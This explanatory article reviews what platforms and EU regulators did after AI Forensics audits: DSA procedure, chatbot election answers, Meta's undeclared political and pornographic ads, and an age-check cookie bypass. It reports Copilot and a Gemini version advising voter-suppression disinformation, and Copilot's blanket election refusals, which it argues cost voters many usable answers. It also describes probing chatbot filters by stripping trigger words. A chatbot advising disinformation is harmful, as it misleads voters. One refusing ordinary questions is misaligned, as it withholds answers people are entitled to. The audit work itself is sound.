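# What platforms and regulators did after AI Forensics and Tracking Exposed reports

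## The auditors, the regulator's powers, and how to tell whether a report changed anything

AI Forensics is a European non-profit organisation, based in Paris, that tests the algorithms of large online platforms from outside and publishes what it finds. It grew out of Tracking Exposed, a project the privacy activist Claudio Agosti began in 2016. Their best-known reports cover chatbot answers about elections, political and pornographic ads on Meta's platforms, TikTok's recommendations and its conduct in Russia, and images generated by X's chatbot Grok. After several of these reports, a company changed a product or the European Commission, the EU's executive, took action against a platform. But platforms change constantly, for many reasons, and seldom explain why, so a change that follows a report may have little to do with it.

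### From Tracking Exposed to AI Forensics

Tracking Exposed started as free software that recorded what Facebook showed to different users, and later covered YouTube, Amazon and Pornhub. *Tracking Exposed Evolution* (Agosti, 2023), written as the project closed, admits that publishing research had not changed how the platforms behaved. The group then spent two years on legal work, which led to nothing conclusive because by the time it had documented one violation, the platform had moved on to another. In Agosti's view, going to the international press did work. In 2022 the group brought in a communications consultant and published three reports on TikTok in Russia, which the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and others covered.

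AI Forensics adopted that lesson, which makes the effects of its reports harder to trace. A report written to draw press attention comes with newspaper stories, politicians' letters and public anger, and a company that gives way is responding to all of them at once.

According to AI Forensics' *About Us*, Agosti, Marc Faddoul and Salvatore Romano founded the organization in 2021. Faddoul had studied YouTube's recommendations at UC Berkeley, and Romano had run research at Tracking Exposed. The old and new names overlapped for a while. Tracking Exposed ended at the beginning of 2023 and completed the handover to AI Forensics that May.

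An external audit starts from what an ordinary user can see and doesn't need the company's consent. Researchers set up automated accounts or browsers, called sock puppets, and give each one a location and a pattern of behaviour. Software then runs the same searches from each, or scrolls through the same feed, and copies ("scrapes") whatever the platform returns. If two sock puppets differ only in country, a consistent difference in what the platform returns suggests that its algorithm treats the countries differently. Volunteers can also install a browser extension that sends researchers what the platform shows them in real use.

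When Tracking Exposed compared the recommendations in YouTube's official data channel with those on the actual page, only a small share matched. AI Forensics' *Annual Report 2023* adds that the official channels platforms offer leave out the data needed to study recommendations. External audits are limited too, because they record outputs. They can show that a platform behaved differently in June than in March, but not who in the company decided on the change or why.

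The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on the risks of online services, also uses the word "audit", but for checks by auditors whom large platforms hire themselves. The platforms publish the auditors' reports along with yearly assessments of their own risks. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call these documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. The Commission can also disagree with the hired auditors. X's auditors concluded that its public archive of advertisements complied with the DSA, but the Commission later decided that it did not.

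### What each step of a DSA case establishes

The DSA reserves its heaviest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the Commission designates one by one. It added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox at the end of August 2026, bringing the total to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. Article 34 requires each service to assess the systemic risks it creates, such as harm to elections or fundamental rights, and Article 35 requires it to act against them.

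The company writes the assessment itself, so the document shows only what the company chose to look at. But a poor assessment can lead to a large fine. On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains that this was partly because Temu had relied on general information about online commerce instead of evidence about its own service. External audits produce evidence about a particular service, so a small non-profit's work can become useful to the regulator.

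The Commission can send a company a request for information under Article 67. A request shows only that the Commission has questions. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission initiates procedures under the DSA* explains that the company must answer by a deadline and risks a penalty for inaccurate or incomplete answers.

When the Commission opens formal proceedings under Article 66, it suspects particular infringements and will investigate them in depth. It can then impose interim measures, adopt a decision, or accept commitments from the company. Opening proceedings does not prejudge the outcome, and the law sets no deadline for ending the investigation. SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act* makes both points about the earliest such case.

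If its suspicion grows stronger, the Commission sends the company preliminary findings, which explain why it provisionally believes the company broke the law. The company can read the file, reply in writing or fix the problem. There had been 13 preliminary findings by June 2026, according to Newman and Brandstätter's (2026) *Big Tech companies to face steady stream of EU digital-law actions*. Only a final decision establishes a breach. That decision can carry a fine of up to 6 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok*, and the company can challenge it in the EU's courts.

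The European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million almost two years after opening proceedings against it. According to the chronology in *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the Commission first requested information on 12 October 2023, opened proceedings on 18 December and issued preliminary findings on 12 July 2024. X's outside advisers then spent five days reading the file in a closed data room, and X replied in September. The breaches suspected at the start included Articles 34 and 35, on systemic risks, but the decision covered only misleading blue checkmarks, the archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. So even when a report helps to open a case, the decision may not address the issue the report raised.

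In *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, Fabbri (2026) worked out from the decision's text that the Commission had built its case from the company's answers, outside studies, expert interviews and its own tests. Outsiders rarely see how a case was built, because the Commission presumes that its evidence should stay secret.

### How companies answer

Companies respond to an audit in roughly five ways: they stay silent, deny the finding, remove the items listed in the report, change the product, or attack the method. According to the Commission's decision, X did not reply when a researcher wrote to it for AI Forensics in April 2024 about an error that blocked automated access to its advertisement archive. Denial and removal take little effort, and removing the advertisements or videos listed in a report does not fix whatever allowed them to appear.

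A report has a larger effect when the company changes its product. AI Forensics' *Technical Report* (2025) on AgeGO, a firm that checks the ages of visitors to pornographic websites, found that users' webcam streams went directly to Amazon's cloud service. AgeGO then named Amazon in its privacy policy and stopped collecting information about which exact videos users were trying to watch. The evidence for both changes comes from AI Forensics itself.

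AgeVerif, which sells the same kind of check, criticized the method. Bouchaud (2025), in *Technical Report*, had run the firm's age-estimation model on labelled photographs and estimated that at the French setting it would admit 11 percent of white minors and 27 percent of Black minors. AgeVerif (2025) objected that the test covered one component of its system, used still images although the real check follows a moving face, and based its fairness conclusions on AI-generated faces. The objection about the single component is fair, and Bouchaud had already acknowledged it. The objection about the faces is wrong, because the main tests used two collections of real photographs and the generated faces were used in an additional test.

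### Four tests for a change

To credit a change to an audit, one needs answers to four questions:

1. Did the change come after the report?
2. Did the company or the regulator name the report?
3. Did a re-test, the same measurement made again later, show a difference?
4. Can one rule out other causes?

Bouchaud found that anyone could skip AgeVerif's age check by adding a cookie with a certain name to the browser. In a point-by-point reply to the report, AgeVerif wrote that it had removed this mechanism "to remove any doubt". The change is easy to link to the report because AgeVerif made it after the report, named the report, and had no other apparent reason to act, since it had never documented the cookie publicly. Without a re-test, though, the only evidence that the bypass is gone is AgeVerif's own statement.

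It is unclear whether the report led AgeVerif to raise its age threshold. In September 2025 the system admitted a visitor in France if the model estimated the person's age at 20 or above, and AgeVerif says it has since raised this to 23. A higher threshold keeps out more minors, which was the report's main concern, but the firm attributes the rise to convergence between regulators and to a certification. AI Forensics published the findings on 28 October, and AgeVerif's reply, also from October, gives no day for the change, so it may well have come before publication.

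Timing can disprove a claim that a report caused a change, but it can't do much to support one. It helps more if the company names the report. Silence is weak evidence that the report had no effect, because companies don't like to admit that a critic was right, and the Commission cannot comment on the findings of open investigations, as its Executive Vice-President Virkkunen (2025), in *Parliamentary question*, told the European Parliament. The best evidence that anything changed is a re-test, provided that the auditors repeat the same steps under the same conditions. But platforms change anyway, so a difference does not identify its cause. Ruling out the alternatives is usually the hardest part. An election may have been approaching, a legal deadline may have fallen in the same month, other researchers may have found the same fault, or the company may have already planned the change.

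### Working for the regulator

The Commission may also cause changes that follow a report, and AI Forensics does some work for the Commission. According to AI Forensics' *Annual Report 2024*, it joined two groups that won tenders under the DSA that year. One, led by Visionary Analytics, supplies market intelligence, evidence gathering and compliance monitoring. The other, led by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, works on recurring risks in EU countries, including gender-based violence and threats to elections and minors. AI Forensics expected the contracts to steady its finances for three years, and its budget grew by nearly 50 percent in 2024. In 2023, contracts of all kinds supplied 18 percent of its budget and grants supplied the rest.

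AI Forensics also joined the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2023, a voluntary scheme that brings platforms and civil society groups together. The organization's *Report September 2025* (2025) lists its participation in the working groups on generative AI and on monitoring elections.

Faddoul, the director of AI Forensics, told Ströbele Romero in 2026 (*We can have retaliation against us*) that regulators sometimes make specific requests and do not always pay for them. The organisation does some of this unpaid work because it fits its mission. Faddoul also complained that much of the available funding comes through EU research calls for three-year projects with ten or more partners, when nobody can predict three years ahead what will most need testing.

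These ties may be how evidence reaches enforcers. The Commission has the legal powers, and AI Forensics does technical work that, in Faddoul's words, "is not what the institutions are best at doing." Such evidence also doesn't depend on trust in whoever collected it. Fabbri argues that researchers without access to confidential company information could in principle reach most of the same findings against X, and the Commission also ran its own tests of the archive.

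A sceptic would say that an organisation with income from the Commission has a reason to investigate the same subjects as the Commission, and to find problems there. AI Forensics describes itself as "fully independent from the platforms", which doesn't cover independence from the regulator. The ties also make it harder to tell whether a report influenced the Commission. When the Commission acts on a subject that AI Forensics has covered, the report may have prompted the action, or the Commission's interest may have come first and steered the auditors. The 2024 annual report presents an official partnership with the Commission, to gather evidence for ongoing proceedings, as a result of the work on Meta's political advertising.

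The sceptics have the stronger argument about claims of influence, but a much weaker one about the measurements, because anyone who doubts those can repeat them. The tenders also can't explain the TikTok reports of 2022 or the chatbot work of 2023, because both came before the tenders.

Working with the regulator also exposes the auditors to the risk of retaliation. At the end of January 2026, the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee published the X decision, which it had obtained by subpoena (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk's X Released by US Lawmakers*). Faddoul blamed the Department of Justice for this. The published version included AI Forensics' name, and Marsh and Seiling's *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (2026) called it "inconsistently redacted". By then Elon Musk, X's owner, had threatened a response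 against the individuals behind the fine, and the US government had announced visa restrictions on a former EU commissioner and four disinformation researchers. The committee's majority considers the whole enterprise censorship, a charge made in the House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026). Faddoul said that the Commission offers no protection against retaliation, and asked for a legal safe harbour for public-interest research.

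Most claims about what the audits achieved come from the auditors. Agosti wrote that the 2022 reports forced TikTok to change or clarify its content policy each time. In its annual report for 2024, AI Forensics credited its scrutiny with new safety measures for election queries and called one of its reports a "catalyst" for a formal investigation. Annual reports are also meant to thank funders and attract new ones, and readers don't expect them to discuss other explanations at length. Their claims are worth following up, but the evidence has to come from what the companies and the Commission said and did at the time.

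## Microsoft's and Google's changes to chatbot answers about elections

In August 2023, AI Forensics and another non-profit, AlgorithmWatch, began asking Microsoft's chatbot about elections. Microsoft had added the chatbot, then called Bing Chat and now Copilot, to its search engine, Bing, that February. The chatbot uses a language model from OpenAI to summarize web pages that Bing finds, and it links to those pages, which makes its answers look well supported.

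### The 2023 study of Bing Chat

The study covered the Swiss federal election of 22 October 2023 and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse two weeks earlier. Romano, Angius and colleagues describe the method in *A Dataset to Assess Microsoft Copilot Answers in the Context of Swiss*. Political scientists and local journalists helped write questions that voters might type, such as how to vote, who was standing and what the polls showed. Automated browsers with Swiss and German internet addresses put the questions to Bing Chat in four languages and saved 5,561 answers. Thirteen people who knew the local politics then rated 1,374 of the answers. They found factual errors in 30 percent and judged 31 percent entirely accurate. In the other 39 percent, the chatbot mostly refused, answered a different question or warned that its information might be incomplete.

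Bing Chat gave wrong election dates, named outdated candidates and invented scandals about real politicians, sometimes citing a reputable source for the scandals. The raters marked 24 percent of answers as misleading and 12 percent as nonsensical, with some overlap. A voter would have had trouble spotting the misleading ones.

Before the first findings came out that October, Microsoft's German branch received a list of questions that had produced wrong answers. According to Helming in *Microsoft's Bing Chat*, it replied that it had improved Bing Chat by basing answers on the top search results. It also advised people to use the chatbot's "Precise" setting for sensitive topics, but in December the chatbot still opened in "Balanced" mode. AI Forensics' *Prompting Elections* found little change in a second sample taken a month after Microsoft's promise. Microsoft had corrected some answers,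 but the chatbot still invented controversies and got Swiss candidates' cantons wrong.

The Commission responded too. It called the findings highly relevant to the DSA and reserved the right to act, Helming writes.

### The Nieuwsuur test and the refusals that followed

On 14 March 2024 the Commission sent requests for information about generative AI to eight services: Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Bing and Google Search. It asked what they were doing about false information from chatbots, viral deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. The services had until 5 April to answer the questions about elections and until 26 April for the rest, according to Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny*.

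That spring AI Forensics also worked with Nieuwsuur, a Dutch public television programme, to test Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Romano, Stanusch and colleagues list the ten prompts in *Chatbots*. Nine asked for fairly ordinary political help, such as winning over farmers or deciding where to hang posters for the European Parliament election in June. The tenth asked for a strategy to keep Dutch voters at home. Copilot suggested spreading "deliberately incorrect information" through anonymous channels, along with slogans such as "the EU wants to ban our cheese".

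Nieuwsuur sent the findings to the companies. OpenAI did not comment. Microsoft said it had examined the results and was adjusting answers that broke its terms of use. The only available source for that wording is IO+'s *AI chatbots from major tech companies caught recommending disinformation*, a news summary written by an AI tool. When AI Forensics repeated the prompts in late April, Copilot no longer gave advice on spreading disinformation, and Gemini refused all ten prompts in both English and Dutch. Nieuwsuur published its story on 3 May. On 9 May, Microsoft began blocking all election-related queries, according to *From "Googling" to "Asking ChatGPT"* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025).

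The block had large gaps. On 22 May Copilot still answered nine of the ten campaign prompts in Polish. Correctiv's *Don't bother asking AI about the EU elections* (2024) reports that Copilot refused to name the German parties' lead candidates when asked in English. In German it named one correctly and failed to find the others, and in Russian it listed politicians who weren't leading their parties' campaigns.

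Google's changes were only partly due to the Nieuwsuur test. On 11 April Democracy Reporting International, a research group in Berlin, had published its own study of chatbots and the European election, in which 27 of Gemini's 100 answers were wrong or partly wrong. Google replied that it would restrict such answers, according to the group's follow-up, *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation*. Gemini was already refusing some questions in Spanish during the April study, according to a news report carried by Nordot, so Google had some limits in place before it made that promise. In late May the group found that Gemini refused every question in all ten languages tested.

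The evidence is better for Microsoft, which said it was acting on Nieuwsuur's results and whose chatbot then answered the same prompts differently. But its wider block of 9 May could have had other causes. The company had received the Commission's March request, the European election was a month away, and on 26 April the Commission had published guidelines for protecting elections. Those guidelines, *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms and Very Large* (2024), recommend that chatbots use official sources for election information and warn users about errors, and that companies measure the accuracy of election answers and filter out prompts that break their own rules on elections.

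The Commission's second request, which was legally binding and went only to Microsoft, came on 17 May, eight days after the block, so it can't have caused it. Romano and colleagues write that Microsoft and Google made their changes after a formal Commission request, but they link to the announcement of this later request. In *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024), the European Commission explains that it suspected Bing of breaching the DSA over the risks of generative AI. It gave Microsoft until 27 May to provide internal documents missing from its first reply, with fines of up to 1 percent of annual turnover if the company failed to answer.

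Neither the press release nor the notes to the election guidelines mention AI Forensics, although the notes cite papers by other campaign groups, such as Access Now. The 2023 study may well have influenced the Commission, which had called it highly relevant, but no public document confirms that it did.

### How the moderation layer works

The refusals seem to come from a moderation layer, a filter around the language model that leaves the model unchanged. The filter estimates how risky the prompt and the chatbot's answer are, and replaces the answer with a stock sentence if the risk is above a set level. Copilot's sentence said that it couldn't respond to this topic and pointed the user to Bing's search results. Romano and colleagues saw the replacement in the web page's code, where a block labelled as a disclaimer appeared instead of the usual text.

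To find out which words triggered each chatbot's filter, the researchers removed election-related words from a blocked prompt until the chatbot answered. Gemini's filter reacted to many more words than Copilot's. In Polish, they found only one word that triggered Copilot's.

If a company makes such a filter stricter to stop more harmful questions, the filter also blocks more harmless ones.

### The July 2024 re-test

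In July, AI Forensics measured how often the filters worked, together with students and researchers at the University of Amsterdam. They wrote 50 questions about the European election and 50 about the coming US election. The questions covered topics such as who could stand and which party was most tolerant. They prepared each question in ten languages and put it to Copilot twice.

Copilot blocked 502 of the 1,000 queries about the European election and 542 of 1,000 about the US election. For the European election, it blocked 90 percent of queries in English, 80 percent in Polish and 72 percent in French, but only 28 percent in German, the EU's most widely spoken native language. The rates for Dutch, Greek, Romanian and Swedish were about as low. In a separate test in five languages, Copilot blocked 81 percent of prompts containing "European parliamentary" elections, but 62 percent when the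 same prompts said "Euro" elections instead.

The researchers entered 100 prompts by hand in five languages, and Gemini blocked 98 of them. The other two were requests in German for the latest election news, which Gemini answered with YouTube Music links, including one to a Dua Lipa song. ChatGPT had no election filter and answered most questions in detail, but it got some wrong. For example, it claimed that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory, when five do.

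Google had put its filter only on the Gemini website, which left companies that build Gemini into their own products through a developer interface to add their own safeguards. The researchers used that interface to try the ten Nieuwsuur prompts on three versions of the model. None refused a single prompt, though the website had refused all ten in April. When asked how to keep Dutch voters at home, one version suggested false claims about voter registration deadlines. Eight OpenAI models didn't refuse any of the prompts either.

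### AlgorithmWatch's test of the German state elections

AlgorithmWatch ran a larger test that summer without AI Forensics, around the elections in Thuringia and Saxony on 1 September and in Brandenburg on 22 September. It collected 598,717 responses from Copilot, Gemini and two OpenAI models to 817 prompts, according to its report *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*. It reported its findings on the first two elections to the companies and used the third to check whether anything had changed.

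Copilot's moderation rate rose from about 35 percent in August to about 80 percent. AI Forensics, a separate group using different questions, had found a similarly low rate of 28 percent in German in July. AlgorithmWatch saw no change at Google or OpenAI. When queried through the developer interface, Gemini gave inaccurate answers 45 percent of the time before the first elections and 60 percent of the time before the third.

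This is the best evidence in the case that an outside test changed a product. AlgorithmWatch planned the second measurement in advance, Microsoft was the only company that worked with it, and only Microsoft's chatbot improved. Microsoft may also have been tightening its filter for the US election in November, but that would not obviously explain why the chatbot improved so much in German within a few weeks. The credit belongs to AlgorithmWatch, and to AI Forensics only as its partner in the 2023 study.

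The effect on voters was smaller than the rise in blocked questions from 35 to 80 percent suggests. When Copilot did answer, about 5 to 10 percent of its answers contained clear errors. If that rate stayed the same, Copilot answered about 65 of every 100 questions in August and got roughly 3 to 6 clearly wrong, while after the change it answered about 20 and got 1 or 2 wrong. Usage data that Microsoft gave AlgorithmWatch showed a few thousand queries that were probably about the elections in the four days around each one. For every thousand such queries, the stricter filter would have prevented roughly 20 to 45 wrong answers.

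Copilot probably became more accurate after 2023, but comparing these figures with that year's 30 percent does not show by how much. The 2023 figure is a share of all responses, including refusals and evasions, and covers any factual error, while the 2024 figure is a share of the answers given and covers only clear errors. The questions, elections and raters also differed. The choice of questions can matter a great deal. When Democracy Reporting International asked about voting procedures in May 2024, 11 of the 30 answers Copilot gave were wrong or partly wrong. Marsh, in *In the run-up to the German federal state elections*, wrote in August 2024 that chatbots had improved in some respects since the year before. Nobody has shown that the audits caused any sharp improvement between 2023 and the summer of 2024, since the underlying technology was also changing.

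### Whether refusing serves voters

Democracy Reporting International argues that no answer is better than a partly wrong one, because the user can look elsewhere. Romano and colleagues also favour having chatbots refuse questions on sensitive topics such as elections. A voter who is given the wrong registration deadline may register too late to vote.

A filter blocks good answers along with bad ones, in proportions that depend on how accurate the chatbot is. In Democracy Reporting International's April study, Copilot got 21 of 50 questions about voting procedures wrong or partly wrong. In May it refused 20 questions and got 11 wrong. That is 10 fewer wrong answers and at most 10 fewer acceptable ones, which seems worthwhile. The stricter filter looks much worse on AlgorithmWatch's figures. It removed about 2 to 4 clearly wrong answers per 100 questions and about 40 without clear errors,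 so voters lost between 9 and 19 usable answers for each bad one avoided.

The filter also blocked the wrong questions. AlgorithmWatch found that Copilot blocked about 80 percent of questions about how the elections worked, but sometimes only 2 percent of those about parties or candidates. Official sources can answer most questions about procedure, but there is often little reliable material about lesser-known candidates. AlgorithmWatch found that models sometimes made up stories, including scandals, when they lacked such material.

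Refusing to answer any election questions was a reasonable emergency measure in the spring of 2024, when the chatbots were making many mistakes and an election was weeks away, but it makes less sense once most answers are right. AlgorithmWatch recommends sending people to reliable information written by humans. For a question about voting procedures, a direct link to the electoral authority would be more useful than a page of search results.

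### After the elections

Copilot's stricter filter may not have lasted. About three months after the July test, AI Forensics' researchers asked Copilot the 50 questions about the European election again, by hand and in four languages. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Copilot blocked only about 30 percent of them.

| When | Who measured | Election and language | Share Copilot blocked |
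|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Romano and colleagues | European, English | 90% |
| July 2024 | Romano and colleagues | European, German | 28% |
| August 2024 | AlgorithmWatch | German states | about 35% |
| September 2024 | AlgorithmWatch | German states | about 80% |
| About October 2024 | Stanusch and colleagues | European, English | 30% |

The last two rows don't necessarily conflict. The autumn test did not include German, and it asked about an election held four months earlier. Microsoft may have relaxed the filter for that election while keeping it for others. That would fit the Commission's guidelines, which recommend keeping special measures for at least a month after a vote. But Microsoft did not announce the change, and the researchers discovered it by chance. No later measurement of Copilot's refusals seems to have been published, so it is unclear whether Copilot still blocks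 election questions in 2026.

Microsoft's replies to the Commission's requests remain unpublished, and the Commission has announced no formal proceedings over Copilot, according to Çetin and colleagues, who have updated their report several times since December 2025. Bing's DSA reports describe Copilot's classifiers, filters and blocklists, but Microsoft argues in them that these measures are not "content moderation" as the law defines it, because the chatbot's text doesn't come from users.

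Dutch politicians have also taken up the subject, though not because of the Nieuwsuur test. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked about websites that use language models to give voting advice, some of which had recommended parties that weren't standing. The interior minister's reply, in Bikker and Heerma's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026), mentions talks with chatbot companies about their responsibilities during elections. The minister attributes those talks partly to a report by the Dutch data protection authority, which had found that chatbots put the same two parties first more than half the time.

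Chatbots that do answer election questions still make many mistakes. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news and found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI did not test Copilot.

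## Meta's political and pornographic advertising

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps a public archive of their ads called the Ad Library. Since August 2023 the archive has covered every ad aimed at people in the EU, because Article 39 of the DSA requires it. AI Forensics used it to study political ads in 2024 and pornographic ads in 2025, and says that both studies led to official action against Meta.

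### Undeclared political ads

Meta counts an ad as political if it concerns a candidate, a party, an election, or a disputed social issue such as immigration, health or the economy. Advertisers have to declare such ads themselves. A declared ad carries a "paid by" label and can only be shown to users in the advertiser's own country. An undeclared political ad avoids both requirements unless Meta detects it.

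Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin (2024), in *No Embargo In Sight*, measured how often Meta caught undeclared political ads. They labelled more than 3,000 ads in 14 languages by hand, following Meta's definition of political advertising, and used them to train a language model to recognise political ads from their text. They then ran the model on 30 million ads launched in 16 EU countries in January and February 2024. Advertisers had left 66 percent of the political ads undeclared, and Meta had caught less than 5 percent of those. Meta did best in Ireland, the only English-speaking country in the study, where it caught 22.8 percent, compared with 3.9 percent in Hungary.

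Meta also wrongly labelled ads as political. The researchers checked samples by hand, deciding borderline cases in Meta's favour, and found that 60 percent of the undeclared ads Meta had moderated as political did not fit Meta's own definition of a political ad. In its annual report for 2024, AI Forensics misstates this result as 60 percent of reviewed ads breaking Meta's political advertising rules.

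The 5 percent figure depends on how accurate the model is. It did well on labelled examples that the researchers had held back from training, but they had deliberately collected many political ads for that set, while most real ads are commercial. If 2 percent of the 30 million ads were political and the model wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, about a third of the flagged ads would be commercial ones that Meta was right to leave alone. A simpler check also suggests that Meta misses most undeclared political ads. It caught only 16.3 percent of the 293 in France that named President Macron, which should have been easy to identify, though its overall rate remains uncertain.

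### The pro-Russian network and its reach

The researchers also looked for groups of ads that copied, reworded or translated the same text, which suggests a coordinated campaign. One large group promoted financial scams. Another belonged to Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation that imitates the websites of real newspapers. EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation, had exposed the operation in September 2022, and Meta had attributed it to two Russian companies later that year.

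Bouchaud and colleagues found 3,826 Doppelgänger ads aimed at France and Germany between August 2023 and March 2024. Meta had moderated less than 20 percent of them. Their summary gives the 3,826 figure as pages rather than ads, but the two counts may be close because the network often used a page only once. The network followed the news closely. After Germany's governing coalition agreed in November 2023 to double military aid to Ukraine, the network ran 463 ads in Germany in under three weeks, criticising the coalition and its support for Ukraine.

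According to the report, the ads reached more than 38 million accounts. Meta defines an ad's reach as the number of accounts that saw it at least once. The researchers added up the reach of all the ads, so someone who saw ten of them counts ten times, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The daily average they give for France, 138,590 accounts, adds up to about 32 million over the period, or nearly half the French population. Probably far fewer different people saw the ads. AI Forensics was later less careful on its project page for *No Embargo In Sight* (2024), which refers to 38 million "users" in four countries instead of two.

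People who see an ad also don't necessarily believe it. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, notes in *EU investigating Meta for suspected failures over Russian election interference* that independent researchers, including some in the French government, did not consider Doppelgänger particularly effective.

### Whether the report started the Commission's case

Bouchaud and colleagues asked the Commission to open proceedings against Meta. They published on 17 April 2024, and the Commission opened formal proceedings on 30 April. AI Forensics later called its report a "catalyst" for the case.

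The Commission's announcement, reproduced in CDE Almería's *European Commission initiates formal proceedings against Facebook and Instagram* (2024), sets out four main suspicions:

- Meta did too little about deceptive ads, disinformation campaigns and coordinated fake accounts.
- It demoted political content in users' feeds without meeting the DSA's requirements on transparency and risk.
- It was shutting down CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts in real time, shortly before the European election and without an adequate replacement.
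- Its systems for reporting illegal content and for contesting moderation decisions did not work properly.

Only the first overlaps with *No Embargo In Sight*. The Commission based the case on its own analysis, Meta's risk assessment of September 2023, the company's answers to several requests for information, and "publicly available reports" that it did not name. AI Forensics' report may be one of them. In the same announcement, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen thanked the Czech prime minister, Petr Fiala, for raising the issue at European level and mentioned Belgium, which had triggered an emergency exchange of information between EU governments.

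The Commission almost certainly spent more than thirteen days preparing this case. It had held Meta's risk assessment for seven months and had already questioned the company on four subjects. In the case against X, 67 days passed between the first request for information and the opening of proceedings. Mendoza (2024), in *EU reportedly plans to investigate Facebook and Instagram*, also relayed reports of the Meta case from Politico and the Financial Times on 29 April, before it opened.

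Other groups had already published similar evidence. In June 2023, CheckFirst, a Finnish company that investigates disinformation, described scam ads that imitated news sites. That October, Reset, a campaign group, found a large network of fake Facebook pages and about 300 political ads. DFRLab, a research group, had found 563 Doppelgänger ads by early 2024. When EU DisinfoLab collected reactions to the new proceedings, CheckFirst connected the proceedings to its work on scams, and AI Forensics connected them to its work on political ads.

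*No Embargo In Sight* put the operation's scale at five to ten times earlier estimates and came out less than two months before the election. That could have strengthened the Commission's first suspicion or sped up the announcement. The Commission also later hired AI Forensics to gather evidence. But no public document attributes either effect to the report, and most of the case would have existed without it.

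In response to the Commission's announcement, Meta said it had "a well-established process for identifying and mitigating risks on our platforms" and would provide further details. It also confirmed that the investigation targeted Doppelgänger, according to Engadget's *The European Union is investigating Meta's election policies*. Meta did not dispute AI Forensics' figures or promise any change in its statement.

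### The May 2024 re-test

AI Forensics and CheckFirst looked again just before the election. AI Forensics' *Pro-Russian Ads Campaigns Approved by Meta* (2024) lists at least 275 pro-Russian ads that ran without a political disclaimer between 1 and 27 May. Their combined reach was 3,075,063 accounts, again with possible double counting. Italy accounted for almost half of that, though the April report had described the network's activity only in France and Germany.

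Meta was still approving ads that broke its own rules after the report and after the Commission had opened its case. One campaign of nine ads in Italy, which lamented that young people were leaving the country, reached 427,850 accounts. The re-test does not show whether Meta had become better or worse at catching such ads, because nobody knows how many it had stopped. The researchers also searched only for ads containing chosen keywords, such as "Ukraine", whereas the first study had classified every ad. They could have missed ads that Meta had removed for breaking its rules, since their text may disappear from the archive.

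AI Forensics described the results as an escalation. Dividing each country's total by the 27 days gives a different picture for France and Germany:

| Country | Average daily reach, August 2023 to March 2024 | Average daily reach, 1–27 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 138,590 | about 31,600 |
| Germany | 37,326 | about 15,900 |
| Italy | none reported | about 53,400 |
| Poland | none reported | about 13,000 |

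The lower figures for France and Germany could mean that Meta was blocking more of the ads, that the network had moved its money to Italy and Poland, or that the keyword search found fewer of them. The evidence is stronger for a spread to new countries than for an overall rise. The operation was hard to stop, and The New York Times was still reporting Meta's failures in January 2025, in *Russian disinformation campaigns eluded Meta's efforts to block them* (2025).

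### Meta's withdrawal from political advertising

In July 2025 Meta announced that it would stop accepting ads about politics, elections and social issues in the EU that October, the biggest change to political advertising on its platforms. It blamed the EU's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which took full effect in October, and complained of unworkable requirements and legal uncertainty. EU governments had adopted the regulation on 11 March 2024, five weeks before *No Embargo In Sight* came out, so the report cannot have led to the regulation.

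The withdrawal did not solve the problem that AI Forensics had found, because a ban works only on ads that Meta recognises as political. Of every 100 political ads in early 2024, advertisers declared about 34, and Meta caught about 3 of the other 66. At that detection rate, a ban would remove about 37 ads and leave about 63 running. Campaigners who declared their ads would lose them, while Doppelgänger, which never declared its own, would be barely affected. The number of undeclared ads still running depends on how much Meta's detection has improved since then.

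### Pornographic ads

On 8 January 2025, AI Forensics published a study of more than 3,000 pornographic ads that Meta had approved over the previous year. The ads promoted sexual enhancement products and dating sites, mostly to middle-aged and older men, and some used a faked version of the actor Vincent Cassel's voice. They were shown more than 8 million times in the EU, a count that can include repeat showings to the same person.

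AI Forensics' *Pay-to-Play* (2025) then compared how Meta treated the same images in ads and in ordinary posts. Meta had approved the images as ads, but detected and removed them when regular user accounts posted them. This is a stronger test than counting political ads, because the images are identical and only the way they were submitted differs. Since Meta removed the ordinary posts, it could not claim that its software was unable to recognise the images.

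Meta was selling ad space for images that it would not let its users post for free. AI Forensics concluded that Meta was exempting paying advertisers from its rules, which goes further than the evidence. Meta may have decided to be lenient with advertisers, or it may have run separate checks for ads and posts and never applied the better one to both.

In Kowatek's *Meta allowed pornographic ads that break its content moderation rules* (2025), a news article on a technology blog, a Meta spokesperson replied that the company bans nudity in both ads and posts, and added, "we are removing the violating content that was shared with us". Meta did not explain why its review had approved the ads or say that it would apply its checks for posts to ads.

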